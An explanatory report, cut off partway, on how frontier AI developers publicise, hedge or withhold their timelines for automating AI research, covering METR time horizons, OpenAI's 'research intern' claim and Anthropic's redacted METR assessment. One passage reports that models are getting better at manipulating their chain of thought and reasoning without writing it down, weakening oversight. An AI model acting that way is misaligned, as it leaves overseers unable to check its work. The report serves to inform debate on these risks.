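# How frontier AI developers disclose, conceal and compete over their timelines for automating AI research

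## What is automated AI research, and why do rivals' timelines matter?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems by writing code, running experiments, analysing the results and choosing what to try next. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, already give a growing share of this work to AI agents, which are language models equipped to carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these companies have published dates by which they hope to automate most of it, while others have disclosed very little. The dates matter to the public because faster research could bring dangerous capabilities before anyone has safeguards for them, and to competitors because a company whose AI improves its own AI might get far ahead of the rest.

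For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about automating AI research, and 20 of them placed it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The paper counts five companies at the frontier. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded and Dario Amodei runs, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and Google later bought, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, has its own models and a history of letting anyone download them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI, makes Grok. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with all five.

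### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text from an enormous collection, which takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Next, they train it on tasks with feedback, often through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to success. Then they test the model, add safeguards, and either release it or keep it for their own use.

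That outline leaves out most of the work. Hyperdimensional's early 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes AI research as mainly a grind for small gains, such as a tweak to the network's structure, a cleaner dataset, or a better tool for launching experiments. The essay repeats Amodei's estimate that together such improvements let a company get about four times as much each year from the same computing power.

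In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists over sixty of these jobs and sorts them into six phases. O\*NET is a US database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entry for computer scientists is too coarse to show which parts of AI research a machine can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) then used the six phases to classify the work OpenAI's researchers do with agents. The table follows an imaginary project through the six phases, starting with a team that suspects presenting training data in a different order would make a model better at mathematics.

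| Phase | What the team does | What automating it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Chooses whether the idea deserves people and chips, and which project must wait | AI sets priorities and divides the computing budget |
| Design | Turns the idea into an experiment and an engineering plan | AI proposes hypotheses and works out how to test them |
| Build | Writes the code and prepares the dataset | AI produces working code and data from a plan |
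| Run | Trains a test model, watches for faults, keeps the hardware working | AI starts, monitors and repairs runs with nobody on call |
| Analyse | Checks whether the gain is real and where it fails | AI interprets results, including ones nobody expected |
| Communicate | Reports to colleagues and to whoever decides what comes next | AI passes on findings, perhaps to other AI systems and without a memo |

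Automation comes in degrees, so Epoch AI also rated each job from 0 to 5. A rating of 2 means the AI speeds up parts of a job that a person still directs. At 4, it completes most of the job from a general request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, it does the whole job with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective.

Progress across the phases is uneven. OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents grew in every category between January and August 2026, yet high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported success rates, which Udinmwen (2026) summarised in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that would take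 a person two to four hours. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a finished model efficiently. Coding is supposed to be the easy part to automate, so the last figure is a reason not to treat AI coding as a single ability.

### From assistance to recursive self-improvement

At the lowest stage of automation, a researcher decides what to do, asks an AI for help with parts of the work and checks all of the AI's output.

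At the next stage, AI carries out whole projects under human direction. A person sets the goal and judges the outcome, and the agent does most of the work in between. OpenAI uses the term "research intern" for a system at the lower end of this stage, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Directing the agent still takes work. Over the six months before OpenAI's September post, a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

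In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. People might still supervise, but the work would no longer depend on them. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to move gradually from assisting people to working autonomously. One academic predicted that once AI could run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

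The idea of automating AI research dates back to at least the mid-1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Good's argument doesn't settle how much each round of improvement helps with the next. If better AI finds further improvements faster than those improvements become harder to find, progress speeds up. If the easy discoveries run out first, progress levels off, which is roughly what critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect. Hyperdimensional quantifies the disagreement, starting from Amodei's fourfold yearly gain in efficiency. With ten times as many researchers, all of them automated, the yearly gain might in principle become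 fortyfold. The essay describes this as unlikely and offers two more modest cases, an eightfold gain and a 4.8-fold gain.

### Why faster steps need not mean faster progress

Even with plenty left to discover, speeding up one phase of research may do little for the whole. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the point about computers in 1967, and engineers call it Amdahl's law. Let *p* be the share of the total time that goes on work which can speed up, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up. Then

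overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that 80% of research work becomes ten times faster and the other 20% does not change. A project that took 100 days now takes 20 days for the unchanged part and 8 for the rest. The total is 28 days, so the project is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed five times. In the 28-day project, the unchanged work takes up about 71% of the time, up from 20%. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own laboratories, with the least automatable tasks taking a larger share of researchers' effort and becoming the bottleneck.

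The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and they may not. A team that can write code with almost no effort might run twenty rough experiments instead of two careful ones, and so need less of the scarce judgement required to choose between them. The law is best used to identify where delays will build up.

A shortage of computing power may limit how much automation speeds up AI research. If a test run occupies a cluster of processors for a week, writing its code in an hour instead of a day barely changes the date of the result. Testing ten times as many ideas takes roughly ten times as much computing power, and the agents that produce the ideas run on the same kind of hardware. Developers must then divide their chips between agents, experiments and paying customers. That decision involves strategy and internal politics, and Hyperdimensional judges it much harder to automate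 than coding.

In Transformer's 2025 explainer *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who studies these scenarios at the non-profit Forethought Research, called limited computing power "the strongest objection" to a rapid explosion in software. He also said that capable AI might get round this limit by finding methods that need less computing power per experiment, such as compressing models or designing better training material. How much computing power such methods could save is unsettled, and forecasts of an explosion depend heavily on the answer. OpenAI's own records do not settle the question, because although the number of experiments per researcher reached a new high in August 2026, the company's supply of chips had also grown a great deal.

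### How METR measures what agents can do

The best-known gauge of progress towards automation is METR's time horizon. METR is an independent non-profit that measures AI capabilities and reviews developers' claims about risk. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

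A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works alone. It also does not mean that the agent can do every task a person finishes in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest. Task lengths are also based on the time needed by a person new to the project, such as a contractor, who would need longer than someone familiar with the code.

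In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked an earlier version of the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

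A harder problem is that tasks with checkable answers differ from most research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success, estimated from benchmark scores, with OpenAI's and Google's records of agents at work inside the companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Impossible internal tasks may explain part of the gap, an objection Naam addresses, but even the smaller gap is wide enough that a large real difference could remain. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. AI is advancing quickly in the phases of research where a machine can check the answer, but the time horizon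 is a much weaker guide to progress in Decide and Design.

### Why a rival's timeline is strategic information

If two companies start level and one doubles its pace of research through automation six months before the other, the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old rate in those six months, while the follower makes half a year's. If both then continue at the doubled pace, the follower stays three months behind. But if each gain in capability also raises the leader's pace, the gap widens for as long as the process lasts. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A company that fears the second has reason to want to know when its rivals expect to automate research, because that affects how it should use its chips and whether it can slow down without falling too far behind.

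The public would also not see much of the relevant progress. Developers use internal models, which they have not released to the public, while they test and refine them. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. If the time horizon at the frontier doubles every 3.6 months, six months is long enough for it to triple.

The gap between internal and public models could grow. Among the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason was that a release would help competitors. The second was that chips are scarce, and computing power sold to customers cannot go into research. But companies also need revenue and investment, so holding back a good product is expensive. Most of the researchers Transformer spoke to in 2025 thought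 that internal models were only one release ahead, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said of companies' supposed secret models, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." That was a judgement about 2025, and Davidson expected the incentive to change once AI drove most of the research.

Developers already treat some of this information as valuable to rivals. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and said it was withholding material "that could accelerate other AI developers".

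### Targets, forecasts and measured acceleration

Public debate about timelines often confuses three kinds of statement. A target is a date that a developer says it is working towards, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It is evidence of what the developer intends and where it will spend money, and the developer can miss it without having been wrong about anything. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which events can prove wrong. A measured acceleration compares the current rate of progress with that of a stated earlier period, as in METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. It describes the recent past, and its size depends on the period chosen for comparison.

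Announcements do not always make clear whether a date is a forecast or a goal. When Altman presented OpenAI's dates in October 2025, he used the phrase "We think it is plausible", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. That wording suggests a cautious forecast, but the company now calls it a goal.

Forecasters also build on measurements, which makes forecasts and measurements easy to confuse. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster. They based this on METR's estimate for Anthropic and METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody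 deliberately slows down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the best people in the world. METR measured the doubling, but the 2027 date also depends on assumptions about how much automation speeds up further automation, so someone can accept the measurement and reject the date.

The forecasters add that making progress 1.7 times faster is a much bigger change than making staff 1.7 times more productive. By Amdahl's law, if half of a research cycle is spent waiting for computers and that wait doesn't get shorter, the human half must go nearly six times faster for the whole cycle to run 1.7 times faster. A company that reports a large gain in its researchers' productivity may therefore be improving its models only slightly faster.

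## What has OpenAI said about its timeline?

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI also presented a new corporate structure, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced two targets: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI, 2025). In September 2026 the company declared the intern target met. Outsiders can learn only so much from that declaration, because OpenAI had specified the deadline much more clearly than the system.

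### What OpenAI promised in October 2025

Pachocki described the intern as a system that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a large amount of computing power. He said the 2028 system would deliver larger research projects autonomously. Altman spoke more loosely of an "intern-level AI research assistant" and a "legitimate AI researcher". The next day Altman repeated the targets in a tweet and added that the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces the tweet.

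The Information highlighted Pachocki's "very specific prediction" from the event. But neither Pachocki nor Altman said how long a task the intern should be able to do, how often it should succeed, how much help it could have or who would check. Altman argued that setting and defining a goal for an automated researcher was more useful than trying to agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence, but he didn't go on to define the goal.

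Pachocki suggested thinking about progress in terms of how long people would need to do the tasks that models can do. He put the current figure at about five hours, because models had matched the best contestants in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. METR's time horizon for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, was less than half that. The two figures measure different things, so OpenAI would have needed to specify which measure it was using if it had set a target in terms of task length.

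Altman said he published the dates because automated research could have such large effects that the public ought to know about the plans. Pachocki added that OpenAI was already organising its work around the dates. But he also said they might be "quite wrong", and Altman said OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". In the tweet, Altman called the targets "internal goals", so OpenAI was describing the dates as both goals and forecasts from the start.

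OpenAI also stood to gain financially from promising automated research by a set date, because it needed to raise capital. In the same livestream, Altman put the company's commitments to build data centres at about $1.4 trillion and said it would need much more if Pachocki's research plans worked out. He called a stock market listing the most likely way to raise the money. The dates may still be sincere, but a rival trying to infer OpenAI's real expectations has some reason to discount them.

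An audience member asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones. Pachocki answered that the company hadn't been "withholding something extremely crazy". Altman said that OpenAI usually develops many separate improvements and can predict fairly well what they will achieve together, and that it already had many of those pieces. By Altman's account, OpenAI's lead over its public models was mostly in unfinished parts, which are harder for outsiders to assess than a finished model.

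### How the intern acquired a definition

OpenAI's *Hello World*, the December 2025 post that opened a blog for its safety researchers, said the company was studying how to develop and deploy AI safely, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement". During the October livestream, the term had come up only when Altman answered a question about working with rivals. The December post added no dates or measures. Its one footnote repeated a passage from OpenAI's November post *AI progress and recommendations*, which raised the question of "whether the whole field should slow development" as systems capable of recursive self-improvement come closer.

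The missing task length appeared in March 2026, when the MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. Pachocki described the 2028 system as "a whole research lab in a data center". Because the article came out before September, OpenAI did not invent the "few days" standard that month to fit its results. But it settled on the standard months after announcing the target, when it already had a better idea of what its agents could do.

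In July, a reporter from The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, about progress towards the intern. Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6, the company's newest model, over a human research intern for most tasks. He was speaking casually, but he was comparing the AI with an actual intern, and the official definition includes no such comparison.

### The evidence OpenAI published in September 2026

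On 6 September OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had the AI research intern. It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference on 29 September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.

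Most of the published evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. The median researcher used them modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI calculated the daily figures at the prices it charges outside customers, which may differ from its own computing costs. It also counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. In November, Udinmwen reported that top researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day.

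The most quoted figure is that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company counted every eight hours of agent running time as one workday, so agents run for about 25 hours for each day a person works. That is roughly equivalent to one agent per researcher running day and night. The ratio has risen steeply, as it was below one until June.

However, running time measures effort rather than results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all day on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the day finding a real improvement. A better model that did the same jobs in half the time would lower the figure.

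A drop in how often OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for technical help may be better evidence. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and worked on improving its systems instead. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the traffic. Agents seem to have taken over support work that people used to do and that used to hold up research. But technical support is a narrow job, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the work.

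OpenAI also tried to measure how often agents succeed, using an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge the result. It excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The November follow-up gave figures for work without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

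Those are large gains in seven months, but researchers chose the tasks, and their choices changed over the year. If they learned which jobs suit an agent, the success rate would rise even if the agents did not improve. But the agents improved by more than the figures suggest if researchers gave them harder jobs as their confidence grew. OpenAI says that researchers did start delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which supports the second explanation. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every few months would show how much the agents themselves had improved.

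The September figures support the claim that agents have changed how OpenAI's researchers spend their days, but they are only weak evidence about the speed of AI progress. They don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures. Extra computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments, and planning was still a tiny share of agents' output.

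### Could OpenAI have missed the target?

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complains that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Self-grading would matter less if the definition were precise, because others could then check the result. OpenAI's definition is imprecise in two places.

The word "including" makes OpenAI's definition of the intern vague. The intern must be able to do tasks that take a few days, but OpenAI did not say how many of them or how reliably. Three days after the announcement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that agents could perform "some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days", a claim that only a few such tasks would satisfy. The phrase "under human direction" is just as vague.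 A person had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The definition allows this, and would also allow intervention in all of them.

Whether OpenAI met its target therefore depends on which standard a reader brings to it:

| Possible standard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete some tasks of a few days, with human direction | OpenAI's announcement | Met, on OpenAI's word |
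| Agents complete half of checkable tasks that take a professional about three working days | METR's time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models | Met by November 2026; unclear for September |
| Agents complete half of OpenAI's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided | 35% success in October, according to EconoTimes | Not met |
| The intern runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | OpenAI gave no such count in September | Unknown |

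The third standard is stricter than anything OpenAI promised, because interns work under supervision. It is also the closest to what many people would imagine when they hear that a company has automated a junior researcher. METR's result makes the announcement more credible than the internal success rates alone would, but only for tasks with checkable answers.

OpenAI never said exactly what would count as an intern, so only a wide miss would have been recognizable. If its agents had still been failing at one-hour tasks in September 2026, hardly anyone would have accepted that it had an intern. A rival can conclude from the announcement that OpenAI's agents are now doing substantial research work, which other evidence also supports, but not that OpenAI forecasts its own progress well just because the announcement came on time.

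The 2028 target, on which OpenAI reports "strong progress", will have the same problem. In October 2025 Pachocki described a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver projects autonomously. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was aiming for an AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance both AI and its safety. The two descriptions are compatible, since many human researchers work independently under a supervisor. But the newer one allows much more human help, and OpenAI did not attach a task length or success rate to it. Anyone who wants to judge the claim in March 2028 would benefit from writing down a test before then.

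### Automated research and recursive self-improvement

OpenAI has not used the term RSI consistently. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its June proposal for federal law, said that OpenAI saw early signs of RSI in existing systems, and explained the term as AI development "itself accelerated by AI". An automated intern would clearly fit that description. Yet in September Lehane wrote that the multi-day tasks agents could now do were "not recursive self-improvement", only evidence of where AI was heading. He was using the term for the fully autonomous process, which he said "is not happening today".

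The two statements agree on the facts, but they let OpenAI describe the same agents as an early form of RSI when it argues that governments should pay attention, and as something short of RSI when it reassures the public. A rival that read only one of them would misjudge how far along OpenAI believes it is.

Pachocki (2026) stated the company's intentions more directly in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on the same day as the usage figures. He wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because it sees this as "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that internal results led him to strongly expect that AI could keep improving at its recent speed all the way into RSI. This may be the most valuable sentence for a competitor that OpenAI published that month, but it is hard to check because he did not describe the results. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*,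 a report for Fortune, Kahn (2026) pointed out how awkward it was to release the figures alongside an essay in which Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down.

OpenAI also admitted that it does not yet know how to get safely to full, aligned RSI, meaning self-improvement that produces systems that reliably act as people intend. It said that safety research might not keep up with capabilities and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Pachocki gave the example of OpenAI's main way of checking how its models behave in new situations, which is to read their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. To keep that text an accurate record of the model's reasoning, the company avoids rewarding or punishing its contents during training.

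According to Pachocki, the method is becoming less dependable for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. If this continues, people will find it harder to check the AI while handing it more of the research. OpenAI said it would slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable risk, and cited the limits it had placed on training in July and August.

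### The proposal for compulsory tracking

OpenAI said it had released its September figures partly to encourage a norm of public disclosure and to help the field agree on standards of measurement. It promised to keep reporting even if no law required it, while protecting security and proprietary information. It did so on 18 November, in a follow-up that added a comparison of agent use with the cost of human labour and a section on researchers' views of the tools. The follow-up listed lines of code and numbers of experiments as outputs, alongside an index of model capability. The code and experiment counts are only intermediate measures of how fast AI is improving.

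In September OpenAI also said that it and its competitors should be "required to publicly track" their progress towards RSI, a position it traced to the June proposal. Under that proposal, the largest developers would publish regular reports on severe risks, including how they track progress towards RSI. They would share suitable measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. CAISI would develop common methods, and outside assessors it certified would periodically use them to check the companies' numbers. The checks would cover powerful models in use inside a company, which tests before public release can miss.

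OpenAI argued for the plan partly on the grounds that, without shared measures and transparency, competitive pressure among developers could grow and it would become harder to tell when more safeguards were needed. The company has other interests in the plan, which would require rivals to reveal information that OpenAI already publishes voluntarily and replace state laws on the same risks with a single federal law.

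The public might learn less than the slogan suggests. Read literally, the June text would have companies tell the public how they track progress but send the measurements to CAISI. Companies could also remove trade secrets and proprietary information from their reports, and a developer might call the speed at which it is automating its research a trade secret. CAISI could evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

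The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a more practical difficulty with the proposal, arguing that its apparent list of obligations is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Tracking RSI is one example, because companies' reports are comparable only if they all measure the same thing, and OpenAI itself wrote in June that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards RSI. Somebody would have to develop those measures before the law could usefully require them. Until then, each developer can choose figures that suit it, as OpenAI did with agent-workdays.

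## What has Anthropic disclosed, and what has it withheld?

OpenAI set dates for an automated researcher without specifying what would count as one, whereas Anthropic has set no such dates. Anthropic has forecast when very capable AI will arrive, published measurements of how much work its staff hand to Claude, and given METR access to internal data for eleven weeks. It then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders know METR's conclusion about the company's pace but much less about the reasons for it.

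### Forecasts without a target

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan, in which it cited an essay by Amodei and said it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined these as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including computer science. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit that quotes the passage on its blog, knew of no other AI company with an official timeline of this kind. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that something like this timeline was still the company's view.

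The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, regardless of which company builds it. A system that capable could presumably do AI research, so the forecast implies a rough date for automated research without committing Anthropic to one. Events could prove the forecast wrong within months, but rivals can learn little from it about how Anthropic will allocate its chips or which research jobs it plans to automate first.

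Clark came closer to giving a date in May 2026, putting the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). The forecast refers to a system that could plausibly build its own successor. It was a personal view based on public information, so it reveals nothing about Anthropic's internal plans.

A month later, Clark and Marina Favaro wrote *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's fullest public account of its own automation. Its timeline of how work at Anthropic has changed ends with a stage dated "20XX?", in which agents build and train models themselves. Clark and Favaro predict that in 2027 AI could manage tasks that take a person weeks. They are less definite about full RSI, which they say is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. By early December 2026, Anthropic still had not publicly named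 a target date for an automated researcher.

On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company must file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan in the filing, because Anthropic says it will otherwise lose to its rivals. On that reading, Anthropic and OpenAI have much the same goal, but only OpenAI has given dates for reaching it.

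### The June figures

*When AI builds itself* supports its case with several internal measurements, listed in the table. Mythos Preview is a Claude model that Anthropic's staff used before anyone outside the company could.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Records attributing each line |
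| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Count of lines |
| Research staff's output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Median estimate of 4 times | Poll of 130 employees in March 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | The same test for every new model |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Claude judged the sessions |
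| Choice of next step in an investigation | Better than the researcher's in 64% of 129 selected cases | Claude compared the two suggestions |

The share of code Claude writes is the best known of these figures but among the least informative about speed. A company could reach 80% by producing five times as much code, or the same amount with people typing less of it. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that no person wrote by hand. But engineers still decide what the code is for and review it, and the company says human review has become a new bottleneck.

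Anthropic's count of lines of code per engineer measures the volume of code rather than its quality, and the company says that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic is also inconsistent about the baseline, giving it as 2024 in one passage and 2021 to 2025 in another. The two baselines would give different multiples, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

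For the poll, employees had to imagine doing the same projects without any AI, which is hard to do accurately. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-2025 METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. METR began a new trial with newer tools in August 2025 but came to distrust the data, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The newer tools probably do speed people up, but there is no controlled experiment to check the fourfold figure against. Anthropic itself expects the true figure in March was somewhat lower.

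The code-optimisation test is useful because Anthropic repeats it unchanged. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The rise in Claude's speedup from 3 times to 52 times is good evidence that newer models are much better at this task. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training speed. The test also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, the conditions under which AI agents do best.

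Readers can't tell whose agents are better by comparing Anthropic's 76% success rate with OpenAI's 46% for unaided work on tasks of two to four hours, because the two companies sort tasks differently and each uses its own AI to grade them. Anthropic's engineers also choose which tasks to give Claude, and the company acknowledges that changes in workload can change its success rate in the short term.

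Choosing a next step is the only measure in the table that bears on research judgement. Anthropic picked moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whose suggestion was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

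The models beat researchers more easily when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be wrong turns for Claude to win half the time. Anthropic doesn't disclose how common wrong turns are, but its researchers presumably take them less often than that. The improvement between models is evidence about judgement, but the 64% alone is weak evidence on whether Claude should replace the person choosing.

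*When AI builds itself* also describes a research project carried out by Claude agents, whose results Anthropic published in April 2026. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, which is more autonomy than most of OpenAI's published figures show. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

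### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if they really produce eight times as much code. Let *c* be the factor by which code output has grown, and *a* the share of their time that researchers used to spend on coding. If AI helps with nothing except code, a standard economic model gives

gain in a researcher's total output = *c*^*a*

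With *c* at 8 and *a* at one half, the gain is about 2.8.

Extra code may be nearly worthless if thinking and planning are what limit research. Kwa replies that researchers would then have stopped writing so much code and spent their time on something else. The result hardly changed when Kwa varied how easily code could substitute for other work. Kwa's argument assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most, but they may also write code because it has become easy and enjoyable, or because the company measures how much they write.

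The result is more sensitive to how much of the new code is padding. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. At the middle estimate of 1.83, eight times as much code counts as only 4.4 times as much, and the gain in output falls to about 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested a harsher discount, under which AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value. The same formula would put the gain at about 1.6.

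Kwa converted a researcher's output into the pace of AI progress using an estimate that weights labour at 0.55 and computing power at 0.45. Raising 2.8 to the power of 0.55 gives about 1.8, so even a generous reading of the code figure implies less than a doubling in the pace of research. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it had also put AI's contribution "well short of" a doubling.

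### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment, which compared Anthropic's current and past rates of progress, is better evidence than any of the June figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic also showed the team its forecasts for a future model.

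METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations. They also note that, during METR's work, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

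*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models, so it judged Anthropic's pace from records the company supplied and from what staff said about those records.

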